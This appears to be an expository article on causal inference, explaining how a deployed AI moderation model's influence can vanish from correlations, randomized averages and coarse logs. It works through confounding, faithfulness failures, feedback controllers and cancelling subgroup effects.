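# Detecting the causal influence of deployed AI models when aggregate statistics do not show it

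## Causal influence, statistical dependence and the gap between them

A deployed AI model has a causal influence on its surroundings if different outputs would have led people, markets or institutions to behave differently. Operators and auditors mostly look for that influence in aggregate statistics, which are numbers computed over many cases, such as a correlation, mean, rate or accuracy score. These statistics can stay unchanged even when the influence is large. Causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies effects and the evidence for them, explains how this happens.

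The definitions all use the same imaginary example, a discussion forum with a moderation model that scores incoming posts and removes those it scores as abusive. The operator has tuned the model to keep visible abuse, meaning the abusive posts that readers see, near a target level. The model becomes stricter when more abuse arrives and more lenient when less does. Readers therefore see roughly the same amount of abuse however strict the model is at the time, and someone who plots strictness against visible abuse may find no pattern.

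### Two ways to write down an effect

Let the unit i be one day on the forum. Let X = 1 if the model runs strict that day and X = 0 if it runs lenient, and let Y be the number of abusive posts per thousand that readers see. Each day has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) if the model runs strict and Y_i(0) if it runs lenient. Jerzy Neyman proposed this framework for randomized studies, and Donald Rubin later extended it to observational data. The model has an effect on day i if Y_i(1) ≠ Y_i(0), which is also the criterion in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. The size of the effect is usually the difference, Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

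Nobody can observe that difference, because the model runs either strict or lenient on a given day and only one of the two outcomes occurs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An experiment can estimate the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which is the mean outcome if every day were strict minus the mean outcome if every day were lenient.

An auditor might mean either of two claims by "no effect". Swanson, Labrecque and Hernán (2018) state both in *Causal null hypotheses of sustained treatment strategies*. The sharp null hypothesis is that Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) for every i, and the average null hypothesis is that E[Y(1)] = E[Y(0)]. The sharp null implies the average null, but the average null does not imply the sharp null. Comparing two means directly tests only the average null.

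The notation also assumes that day i's outcome depends only on day i's setting. This assumption can easily fail on a forum, because if the strict model drives a user away on Monday, that user won't be there to post on Tuesday. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. We can ignore interference when defining terms, but not in a real audit.

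The other notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x regardless of what would normally determine it. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) use this notation to define X as having a causal effect on Y if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) differs from its distribution under do(X = x′) for some values x and x′.

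The conditional distribution P(Y | X = 1) describes the days on which the model happened to run strict, while P(Y | do(X = 1)) describes all days as they would be if somebody locked the model in the strict setting. To see how much the two distributions can differ, suppose that half of all days are calm, half bring a raid (a coordinated wave of abuse), and visible abuse per thousand posts is as follows.

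| | Calm day | Raid day |
|---|---|---|
| Model lenient | 5 | 20 |
| Model strict | 4 | 9 |

Strict moderation lowers visible abuse from 20 to 9 on raid days and from 5 to 4 on calm days. Raid and calm days are equally common, but the model is strict on 80% of raid days and only 20% of calm days. Four out of five strict days are therefore raid days, and mean abuse on strict days is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. Four out of five lenient days are calm, and mean abuse on lenient days is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8, so the logs show no difference between the two settings. If the operator locked the setting, the mean would be 6.5 under strict moderation and 12.5 under lenient moderation, an average effect of −6.

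In symbols, with Z for the kind of day:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(Y | x, z)

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(Y | x, z)

The two lines differ in one factor. The second uses P(z | x) because observing that the model is strict is evidence of a raid. The first keeps P(z) because making the model strict gives no evidence about whether there is a raid. Z is a confounder, a variable that affects both X and Y, and the second sum mixes its influence into the comparison.

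### Correlation and dependence

Two variables are statistically dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other, so that P(Y | X = x) is not the same for all x. The correlation coefficient measures only how well a straight line describes the relation. Variables with zero correlation can therefore be dependent, although independent variables always have zero correlation if the coefficient exists.

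Suppose that each week the operator lowers the removal threshold by one notch, leaves it alone, or raises it by one notch, with equal probability. Call the move M, with values −1, 0 and 1. Users complain whenever the threshold moves in either direction, so complaints are C = M². The covariance is E[MC] − E[M]E[C] = E[M³] − 0 = 0, because the upward and downward moves offset each other. The correlation is therefore also zero, even though M completely determines C.

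Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives the physical example of a capacitor with a sine-wave voltage across it. The voltage completely determines the current, but a plot of one against the other traces a circle or an ellipse, and their correlation is zero. Mutual information would detect the link, because it measures how much information one variable gives about another and is zero only when the two are independent.

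The forum table has the same property. Visible abuse is usually 9 and sometimes 4 on strict days, and usually 5 and sometimes 20 on lenient days. The two distributions differ but have the same mean. An analyst who looked at the whole distribution would notice that strictness and visible abuse are related, but would still not know why. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out, passively observing two dependent variables cannot settle whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or some third variable causes both.

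### The Markov condition and faithfulness

To get from data to causes one needs assumptions that connect them. The usual starting point is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and no way to follow the arrows back to where one began. For the forum the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and one can add Y → A, where A is the number of complaints from advertisers. (This supposes that the model reacts to incoming abuse. A model that reacts to visible abuse closes a loop between X and Y, and the graph has to give each variable a time stamp to stay free of cycles.)

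The causal Markov condition is that every variable is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes, its "parents" in the graph, are given. Advertisers react only to what they see. Once visible abuse is known, neither the model's setting nor the presence of a raid helps to predict their complaints. Equivalently, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Vᵢ | PAᵢ)

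where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Vᵢ. For the forum this gives P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | X, Z) P(A | Y).

There is a third way to put it, which makes the relation to faithfulness plain. A rule called d-separation reads independences off the graph. A set of variables W blocks a path if the path runs through a member of W at which two arrows do not meet head to head, or if it contains a head-to-head meeting point that lies outside W along with all its descendants. If W blocks every path between S and T, it d-separates them. Write S ⊥_G T | W for separation in the graph and S ⊥_P T | W for independence in the distribution. Then:

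Markov condition: S ⊥_G T | W ⇒ S ⊥_P T | W

Faithfulness: S ⊥_P T | W ⇒ S ⊥_G T | W

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition, and *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) states it in this form. Under faithfulness, variables are independent only where the structure of the graph requires it. Kennaway summarizes the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

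Some methods infer causes from passive data without faithfulness, but they need other assumptions instead. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention one such case, in which passive data suffice if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. Constraint-based methods, which work out the graph from the independences they find in the data, do need faithfulness or a weaker condition. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe the standard procedure, which starts with a graph that links every variable to every other, tests pairs for independence given various sets of other variables, and deletes the link between two variables whenever a test finds them independent. The deletion is justified only if independence in the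 data means that there is no arrow between the two variables in the true causal graph. The Markov condition alone cannot justify deleting a link, whatever the data, because a graph that links every variable to every other fits any distribution.

*A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* (2024) reports that, with faithfulness added, most of these algorithms provably return a graph with the same separations as the true one. Some graphs, such as X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y, imply the same independences, so no independence test can tell them apart. The same paper describes faithfulness as untestable. The usual defence is that violations require a coincidence. If a raid adds visible abuse directly and also removes some by making the model stricter, raids and visible abuse are independent only if the two effects cancel exactly, and for any given graph such exact cancellations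 have measure zero in the space of possible parameters. This argument is good for parameters that nobody chose but poor for control systems, because they act to hold a variable near a target and, as Kennaway argues, produce the cancellation as part of their normal function.

Faithfulness concerns independence, not correlation, so the zero correlation in the forum table does not violate it. However, an algorithm that uses correlations to test for independence would still delete the arrow from strictness to visible abuse. Averin and colleagues list correct test decisions as a separate assumption from faithfulness, and they consider correct test decisions arguably the most fragile assumption in practice.

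### Performativity

So far the model's outputs have been actions. Many deployed models only issue predictions, but these can have effects too. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use "performativity" for a prediction's causal influence on what it predicts. Here the term also covers a prediction's influence on the data the model later receives.

Some predictions are self-fulfilling. When a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Other predictions are self-defeating. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that estimate a job seeker's risk of long-term unemployment. A high score makes a place in a training programme more likely, and if the training works, the person finds a job sooner than the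 score implied. The moderation model's predictions would also be self-defeating if it forecast which threads were about to turn abusive and the operator locked them.

A model's accuracy does not reliably show whether it influenced outcomes. Self-fulfilling predictions raise accuracy and self-defeating ones lower it. A correct prediction that a viewer will watch a video also looks the same in the records whether the prediction influenced the viewer or the viewer would have watched the video anyway.

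A distribution map, D(θ), assigns to each model θ the distribution of data that arises once θ is in use. In Pearl's terms, it gives the distribution under an intervention that sets the model to θ. Performativity means that D(θ) varies with θ. A model can then be the best possible fit to the data that its own deployment generated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a point to an echo chamber, because the data contain no evidence against the model. In the basic map, the distribution depends only on the current model. Rodemann and colleagues use a version in which it also depends on the previous distribution, which suits a forum better because users carry their habits from one day to the next.

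### Three degrees of invisibility

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three layers: which variables are associated, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in this same case had things gone differently. Data from a lower layer are not in general enough to answer questions from a higher one. Hidden influence can similarly be ordered by how much evidence is needed to reveal it.

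In the **first degree**, the effect is missing from passive records but appears in an experiment's average. For the two settings of the moderation model, this means E[Y | X = 1] = E[Y | X = 0] while E[Y | do(X = 1)] ≠ E[Y | do(X = 0)]. In the forum table, both settings average 8 in the logs, but they average 6.5 and 12.5 under intervention. An operator who chose the setting by coin toss each morning would see the difference.

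In the **second degree**, the effect is missing from the experiment's average but appears in subgroups or in the shape of the distribution. Here E[Y(1)] = E[Y(0)], but E[Y(1) | G = g] ≠ E[Y(0) | G = g] for some group g recorded before the treatment, or the share of cases at or below some value y differs between the two conditions, or both. Strict moderation might make newcomers post more and veterans post less by the same total. Length of membership is then an effect modifier, a variable on which the size or direction of the effect depends. Moderation might also leave the mean number of posts per user unchanged but concentrate the posting among fewer users.

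*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) defines the quantities that capture effects the mean leaves out. Conditional average effects capture differences between subgroups, while quantile and distributional effects capture changes in the shape of the outcome distribution. All of them depend only on the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), which a randomized experiment reveals.

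In the **third degree**, the effect is missing from the whole outcome distribution, even under randomization. Y(1) and Y(0) have identical distributions, overall and in every recorded subgroup, yet Y_i(1) ≠ Y_i(0) for some i. This happens even in a simple model that Ibeling and Icard use as an illustration, where X is a fair coin and a hidden second coin determines whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. Every intervention on X leaves Y at fifty-fifty.

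In the forum version of this example, the units are users. Half of them would stay only if the model removed the insults aimed at them. The other half resent removals and would stay only if the model left the insults up, and nothing on record distinguishes the two groups. The model's policy determines whether each user stays, but the retention rate is 50% under either policy, just as it would be on a forum where users ignored moderation and half left at random.

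A randomized trial shows the distribution of outcomes with treatment and the distribution without it, but not their joint distribution, because nobody is in both conditions. This limits what a trial can show even when an average effect is visible. Wu and Wang give two subgroups in which survival is 40% without a treatment and 60% with it. In one, 20% of people benefit and no one is harmed; in the other, 50% benefit and 30% are harmed. A trial would give the same results in both subgroups. More experiments of the same kind may not help. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) constructs systems of n binary variables in which knowing the outcome distribution under every possible setting of every subset of variables still leaves out an amount of information about individual cases that grows in proportion to n.

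Third-degree influence counts as causation under the individual criterion, Y_i(1) ≠ Y_i(0), but not under the definition given by Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, which requires a difference between distributions. They note that some critics reject claims about unobservable alternatives as unscientific because no observation could refute them. This objection has force against anyone who asserts such an influence from outcome data alone. But the degree depends on what the auditor has recorded. If a survey before the experiment had asked the forum's users how they feel about removals, the two kinds of user would form subgroups with large and opposite effects, and the same influence would be second-degree.

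## How an influence can leave no correlation in passive records

### Two paths that cancel

Raids on the forum raise visible abuse directly and lower it by making the model stricter. Two equations show what it takes for these effects to cancel exactly. Let Z be the size of the raid, X the strictness of the model and Y visible abuse, all measured as deviations from their averages, and suppose that the relations are linear:

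X = βZ + U_X

Y = αZ + γX + U_Y

The U terms are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (α + βγ)Z + γU_X + U_Y. Suppose each unit of raid adds 3 abusive posts per thousand (α = 3) and raises strictness by 2 notches (β = 2), and each notch removes 1.5 posts (γ = −1.5). Then α + βγ = 3 − 3 = 0, and raids are independent of visible abuse even though they affect it along both paths. Weinberger (2023) uses equations of this form in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* for the most widely discussed counterexample to faithfulness.

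The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, because the coefficients that satisfy α = −βγ form a surface with zero volume in the space of possible coefficients. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, give the Bayesian version: any smooth probability distribution over the coefficients assigns exact cancellation a probability of zero. They also admit that this argument does little to reassure people who worry about worst cases, and that background knowledge of a domain can make a smooth distribution unreasonable.

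Cases of measure zero can occur often. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares them to the rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. People still encounter rational numbers constantly because they don't pick numbers at random from the number line. Operators don't pick moderation models at random either. An operator who adjusts the model until visible abuse no longer rises during raids is moving it toward the surface α = −βγ.

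### A controller that cancels by design

In Kennaway's examples nobody even has to find the right coefficients. The simplest is an integrating controller:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

On the forum, P is visible abuse and R is its target level. D is the abuse that readers would see if the model stayed at some baseline setting, and O is the amount the model adds or removes by being more lenient or stricter than that. When visible abuse is above the target, O falls until P equals R. The model never measures D. When D is constant, any positive k eventually brings P to the target, so the cancellation doesn't depend on a particular value of k.

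Kennaway simulated this system with R held at 0 and k = 100, which lets the controller settle in about 0.01 seconds. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly over about a second. The run lasted 1,000 seconds, in steps of a thousandth of a second. The standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of the error R − P, a figure called the disturbance rejection ratio. The correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
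|---|---|---|
| Model's output O and visible abuse P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and visible abuse P | Yes | 0.043 |
| Model's output O and disturbance D | None | −0.999 |

An analyst with these records would conclude that the model reacts to incoming abuse and has no bearing on what readers see.

The three numbers follow from the two equations. With R = 0, P is proportional to the rate of change of O. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes each level about as often on the way up as on the way down. (Kennaway's proof rests on the fact that the integral of x·dx/dt is ½x², which stays bounded however long the run.) So O and P are uncorrelated. Since D = P − O, it follows that Var(D) = Var(P) + Var(O) and Cov(P, D) = Var(P), and therefore

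corr(P, D) = σ(P)/σ(D) = 1/23.2 = 0.043

corr(O, D) = −σ(O)/σ(D) = −√(1 − 1/23.2²) = −0.999

Better control pushes the first of these towards 0 and the second towards −1.

D can govern O tightly even though it acts only through P, which is correlated with neither D nor O, because P reflects how fast D is changing. When control is good, O is close to −D, so P is close to (1/k)·dD/dt. Visible abuse is slightly above target while a raid builds, slightly below while it fades, and on target at the peak, however large the raid. The controller adds up these small deviations over time, and the total tracks D.

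The two near-zero correlations have different causes. O and P are uncorrelated because O is an integral of P, which is true even when control is poor. When Kennaway repeated the simulation with k = 1 and disturbances ten times faster than the controller could follow, O and P were still uncorrelated. The correlation between D and P, 0.043, is small only because the controller works well. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, since pairs of unrelated series of this kind and length gave correlations with a standard deviation of 0.023. That noise would shrink in a longer run but the 0.043 would not, so more data would eventually reveal the link from D to P. No amount of data would reveal the link between O and P in same-moment readings.

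The correlation also depends on how the operator runs the controller. If the model set its output in direct proportion to the current error, O = k(R − P), and the target never moved, O and P would have a correlation of exactly −1. A naive analyst would see strict moderation going with high abuse and might blame the moderation. When Kennaway let R vary as much as D in the integrating controller, the correlation between O and P rose to 0.718. The logs thus contain evidence of the model's influence when the operator often revises the target, but not when the target stays fixed.

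The pattern can arise without any automatic controller, as when hospital staff respond to a correct alert and the predicted emergency never happens.

### Thermostats and regression

Economists ran into this problem in monetary policy, and Weinberger cites a discussion from as early as 1966. The best-known version takes its name from Milton Friedman's newspaper article *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003), which compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. Friedman's argument uses the identity MV = Py, in which the quantity of money times its velocity of circulation equals the price level times output. Between 1988 and 1997, velocity rose and the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year. Velocity then fell, and the Federal Reserve let money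 growth reach 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout.

Someone who compared only money growth and inflation over those years would have seen money growth more than double while inflation hardly moved, and might have concluded that money does not affect prices. Friedman concluded that the central bank had learned to use money to keep prices steady. His article does not draw the statistical lesson that an influence can leave no correlation, which later economists attached to his thermostat. Inflation would also have looked the same if money had no effect and prices were steady for some other reason, so Friedman's reading depends on the theory behind the identity as well as the inflation figures.

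Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, reduces the problem to a few lines of algebra about heating a house. For the forum, let X be the abuse that arrives per thousand posts and C the strictness of the model, in units that each take away one abusive post per thousand. Let y₀ be the target for visible abuse Y:

C = a + bX + ε₁

Y = X − C + ε₂

Here ε₁ is error in setting the strictness and ε₂ is everything else that moves visible abuse. Both average zero, and they are independent of X and of each other. Substituting for C,

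Y = X − (a + bX + ε₁) + ε₂ = (1 − b)X − a − ε₁ + ε₂

The expected value of Y when X = x is therefore (1 − b)x − a. For this to equal y₀ whatever the value of x, b must be 1 and a must be −y₀. That leaves

C = X − y₀ + ε₁

Y = y₀ − ε₁ + ε₂

The second line no longer contains arriving abuse (X), so X and Y are independent. The covariance between strictness (C) and visible abuse (Y) is −Var(ε₁), and it comes entirely from errors in setting the strictness. If X has a standard deviation of 10 and the two error terms each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between C and Y is −1/√(101 × 2), or about −0.07.

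This controller reacts to the disturbance itself and has to get b exactly right, unlike Kennaway's, so the measure-zero argument counts somewhat against it. Shalizi points out that with b = 0.999 the cancellation is no longer exact and ordinary methods work again, in principle.

Even with b = 1, regressing Y on both X and C recovers the correct coefficients. Rearranging the equation for C gives ε₁ = C − X + y₀, and substituting this into the equation for Y gives Y = X − C + ε₂, so the coefficients are +1 for arriving abuse and −1 for strictness. The regression works because, on days with the same arriving abuse, strictness still varies a little by chance, which acts as a small unplanned experiment.

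This takes longer when the accidents are smaller. The standard error of the strictness coefficient is roughly SD(ε₂)/(SD(ε₁)√n), where n is the number of days. If the two error terms are equally large, 100 days give a standard error of 0.1. If the operator sets strictness ten times more precisely, reaching the same standard error takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. With perfect control, ε₁ is always zero and C = X − y₀ exactly. Coefficients of +c on X and −c on C then fit the data equally well for every c, including c = 0, which would mean that neither variable matters.

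The method also needs an accurate record of arriving abuse, because small gaps in that record can greatly weaken the correlation. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the experimenter could measure only the part of D that made up 90% of its variance. The sum O + D is identical to P, so with full measurement its correlation with P would be 1. With the measured part in place of D, the correlation fell to 0.132, because the unmeasured part had a standard deviation of 0.318, about seven times P's 0.046.

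The same happens in the thermostat regression. If the auditor records X with an independent error of variance h, and v is Var(ε₁), the estimated coefficient on strictness is close to −v/(v + h) instead of the true effect of −1 when arriving abuse varies widely. If the measurement error has three times the standard deviation of the setting errors, the estimate is about −0.1.

The setting errors must also be accidental. If moderators tighten the model because someone warned them of a raid that X does not record, the extra strictness coincides with extra abuse, and the coefficient mixes the two.

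### Sampling too slowly

Dependence can disappear from the records because readings are too far apart in time. Kennaway shows this with the capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. He replaced the sine wave with a voltage that varied smoothly and at random, so that readings one time unit or more apart were uncorrelated. When readings are close together, plotting voltage against current gives continuous curves, which at least suggest that the two are connected. When readings are more than one unit apart, the plot is a shapeless cloud.

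Mutual information does not help here, although it does with a sine wave. At any instant the random voltage is independent of its own rate of change, so the only evidence is in the relationship between successive readings. The change in voltage between two readings depends on the current throughout the interval, and when the interval is long, a single current reading at the start barely predicts that change. Each recorded value is then nearly independent of every other, even though the voltage determines the current at every moment.

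A forum's records would miss its model's adjustments if the model adjusted within minutes and the operator kept one reading a day. Andersen gives the example of an instrument that samples every 500 milliseconds and so misses a process returning to equilibrium in 50. She adds that a process oscillating around its target will look motionless if the instrument samples it at the frequency of the oscillation. Kennaway discusses one method whose developers recommend sampling at intervals longer than any transient effects. That advice makes the problem worse, because the transient effects are the only evidence in these systems.

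Weinberger is less troubled by this. His example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with a pair of weights that swing outwards and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up. A brief change in the engine's load at time 0 alters its speed, but by time 100, say, the governor has corrected it. The speed is then independent of the earlier load, even though a chain of causes connects them. No second path cancels the first, so the measure-zero argument does not apply. But Weinberger argues that on the slow time scale the brief change in load is not a cause of the speed, just as turning on an oven doesn't cause the long-run temperature of a room with a thermostat. On his view, a slow-scale model that leaves out the arrow from load to speed is therefore correct.

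One day of strict moderation may have no effect on abuse a month later, and monthly records would then correctly show none. But an auditor usually has a broader question about what readers would see if the operator switched the model off for the whole month. Monthly records from a period when the model was always on include no such month for comparison.

### What the data can reveal about faithfulness

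Zhang and Spirtes show that faithfulness can be partly tested, even though it relates the data to a causal graph that nobody has seen. Sometimes the independences in the data do not match any causal graph without cycles. If the Markov condition holds, faithfulness must then have failed, and they call such a failure detectable. A failure is undetectable if the independences perfectly match a graph other than the true one.

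One of their detectable cases involves two fair coins and a bell. The bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Each coin affects the bell, yet the bell rings half the time whichever way a given coin lands. The two coins together do predict the bell, and no graph over the three variables reproduces this pattern faithfully.

In another example, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist, who therefore presses the detonator with his left hand. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the detonator sets off the bomb, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb explodes. The same thing could happen on a forum if a software change sent certain posts to human reviewers instead of the model, and the reviewers removed exactly the posts the model would have removed. The change would affect who removes each post but not what readers see.

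Cancelling paths are harder to detect. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and a weak requirement that the true graph contain no superfluous arrows, every undetectable failure involves a triangle, which is three variables each directly linked to the other two. The raid example is a triangle because raids affect strictness, strictness affects visible abuse, and raids also affect visible abuse directly. When the paths cancel, raids and visible abuse are independent overall but dependent once strictness is known. The same pattern would appear if raids and visible abuse were separate causes of strictness. A discovery algorithm would return this second graph, with the arrow between strictness and visible abuse reversed, and the data would be consistent with it.

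Recording an intermediate variable can break the triangle. If strictness affected visible abuse only through the number of removals, and raids affected removals only through strictness, then logging removals would make the failure detectable. But on a real forum, a raid brings more posts to remove at any level of strictness, and strictness may also deter people from posting abuse. Either effect adds an arrow that creates a new triangle.

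Researchers disagree about whether failures of faithfulness in control systems are detectable. Zhang and Spirtes class a thermostat as detectable. Kennaway checked his own controllers against their triangle condition and found that, in one of them, six of the twelve correlations the condition required to be nonzero were zero. He concludes that the data from each controller are faithful to some graph but never to the real one, which would make the failure undetectable. They differ largely because they make different assumptions about what the analyst has recorded. Zhang and Spirtes use separate variables for the furnace and the temperature at every time step, whereas Kennaway uses one variable per quantity, with a loop between them. Weinberger adds that the Zhang and Spirtes graph has no arrow from temperature to thermostat, so the thermostat in it could not regulate the temperature. Zhang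 and Spirtes's conclusion is therefore most useful to an auditor whose logs are fine-grained enough to show the model responding.

Zhang and Spirtes also describe a cautious version of the standard causal discovery algorithm. The standard version infers the direction of certain arrows from a single set of variables that makes two others independent. The cautious version checks other sets too and returns "don't know" for those arrows if the answers conflict. In simulations by Joseph Ramsey and colleagues, the cautious version was significantly more reliable on moderate samples, even when faithfulness held. Its guarantees still assume that directly linked variables are never independent, and a good moderation model violates that assumption.

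### How often faithfulness fails

Zhang and Spirtes consider undetectable failures unlikely because they all require exact cancellation, though they allow an exception for macroeconomic control. Andersen thinks that anyone studying an evolved system should expect at least one misleading independence from the start. Her main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes greatly with the tides and seasons. The slugs can seal off their mantles, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep internal salinity steady. As a result, internal salinity is independent of external salinity across the conditions in which the slugs live. Slugs with poorly balanced mechanisms would have died and left fewer offspring, so balanced mechanisms became far more common than they would be by chance.

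Something similar probably happens to deployed models, because operators watch a few headline figures, retune a model when those figures drift, and replace it if the drift continues. The models left in service are then disproportionately those whose influence on those figures is hard to see. Weinberger discusses a case with human controllers, in which a city improves its roads, expects people to drive faster, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths unchanged. He remarks that real officials would more plausibly watch the number of deaths and respond to changes than calculate the right number of police in advance. Officials who respond in this way act as a feedback controller like Kennaway's.

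*When Dependence Disappears* proposes a mechanism that needs no controller. In many nonlinear systems, the effect of X on Y depends on a hidden state S, so that Yₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Sₜ), and the effect can change sign with S. The paper's toy example is an ecosystem in which predators reduce the growth of their prey in one phase and have the opposite relation to it in the other. If the system spends equal time in both phases, the two variables look nearly independent in the pooled data. Strict moderation could work this way if it reduced abuse during raids but provoked protest posts in quiet weeks.

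The paper claims that this kind of cancellation arises from the structure of the dynamics and requires no fine-tuning. That seems too strong, because the positive and negative effects must still have about equal weight, and the paper accepts that exact independence is rare. It relies instead on "effective independence", a dependence too weak to detect in realistic samples. An appendix proves that in a strongly mixing system, one that gradually loses all trace of its starting state, the dependence between Xₜ and Yₜ₊ₖ approaches zero as the lag k grows. This supports the point about slow sampling but does not show that dependence vanishes from one step to the next.

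The formula behind the argument averages the effect of X over the long-run distribution of hidden states, P(s), rather than over P(s | x). An intervention on X would average the same way, so where the formula holds, the average effect in a randomized experiment would also be close to zero. The paper offers the formula only as a heuristic and does not pursue this consequence.

Nobody in this debate has counted how often an influence leaves no correlation in real data. Kennaway describes his investigation as theoretical, and the other evidence consists of proofs, simulations and selected examples. There is most reason to expect a missing correlation where somebody is known to be holding a variable at a target. In that situation, an auditor can also disturb the variable and see whether something counteracts the change.

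### Whether near-independence is as bad

Most real cancellations are inexact and leave a weak correlation. Kennaway sets these cases aside, noting the standard reply that weak correlations call for more data, not a new assumption. Andersen replies that researchers can tell a near-cancellation from an exact one only if they know which intervention would expose the difference, and to know that, they would need the causal graph they are trying to find. If the imbalance between two paths is smaller than the measurement error, the data set looks the same whether the cancellation is exact or not.

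Statistical theory partly supports her. Zhang and Spirtes distinguish two guarantees. Under pointwise consistency, the chance of error goes to zero with more data whatever the true state of the world, but the amount of data needed depends on that state. Under uniform consistency, a single sample size limits the chance of error in every possible state. They cite a proof by James Robins and colleagues that causal inference from passive data can achieve only the weaker, pointwise guarantee, even if faithfulness holds, because faithfulness allows dependences arbitrarily close to zero. An analyst who finds no dependence in a large log therefore cannot say how large the log would have had to be to reveal one. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) studies how chance variation in a finite sample can also make several independences disagree with the graph at the same time.

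In the thermostat example, with b = 0.999 and the same standard deviations as before, each extra abusive post that arrives raises visible abuse by 0.001. The standard error of that slope after n days is √2/(10√n), so the slope reaches two standard errors after 80,000 days, or about 219 years. For a single forum, this is in practice the same as exact independence. But a company that ran the same model on a thousand similar forums would have 80,000 forum-days of data within three months, so the difference between near and exact independence would matter to it.

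Even so, the slope of 0.001 measures only the fraction of arriving abuse that the model fails to offset. If strictness were held constant, each extra abusive post that arrived would raise visible abuse by one. The measured slope is accurate for the forum as it runs, but an auditor who used it to predict what would happen without the model's adjustments would underestimate the effect of arriving abuse by a factor of a thousand.

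## How an influence can vanish from a randomized comparison

An operator who assigns the model's setting by coin toss avoids the confounding and feedback that distort passive records, because the assignment does not depend on raids or visible abuse. If one user's setting has no effect on another user's outcome, the difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates the average effect. But that difference can be zero even when the model affects people. Its effects may cancel out, they may depend on a second variable that is equally likely to take either value, or they may reach treated and untreated users alike.

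### Opposite effects in two groups

Suppose the model filters each user's view of the forum separately, and the operator randomly gives half the users a strict filter and the other half a lenient one. The outcome is whether a user still posts a month later. Newcomers and veterans are equally numerous, and they stay at these rates:

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
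| Veterans | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| All users | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An analyst who compares only the totals sees 50% retention in both arms and misses the two very large effects that appear when the results are split by length of membership. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) describes the same problem in A/B tests, the randomized comparisons that online platforms run before changing a product. If half of all users click under either version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned half the users into clickers and the other half into non-clickers. He concludes that an average effect of zero does not show that a change is harmless.

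The cancellation depends on who is on the forum. If newcomers made up 55% of users, the average effect would be 0.55 × 0.6 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.06, and a large experiment would detect it. So a zero average in one year's experiment may not hold after the membership changes, even if the model and everyone's reactions to it stay the same. As with passive records, selection makes near-cancellations more common than they would be by chance. If a company launches only changes that leave average retention intact, it keeps changes whose gains and losses balance.

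### An effect that flips with a second variable

The exclusive-or, written "xor", equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let Y = X xor Z, where X is the treatment and Z is a fair coin:

| Z | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Changing X flips the outcome in both rows, so the treatment affects every unit as strongly as it possibly could. But the outcome rates under intervention are

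P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(Z = 1) = ½

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Z = 0) = ½

and an experiment that records only X and Y finds nothing. The forum users whose hidden attitude to removals decided whether moderation kept them or drove them away had this structure, with the attitude as Z.

Platforms create fair coins whenever they run an experiment that splits users evenly. Suppose one team randomizes the filter (X = 1 for strict) while another team randomizes whether users receive a notice that explains the removal policy (Z = 1 for a notice). Users under the strict filter leave if they get no explanation, and users under the lenient filter leave if they get a notice, because it draws their attention to rules that the model is not enforcing. Then Y = X xor Z, where Y = 1 means that the user leaves. Each team sees half the users leave in each of its own arms and reports no effect.

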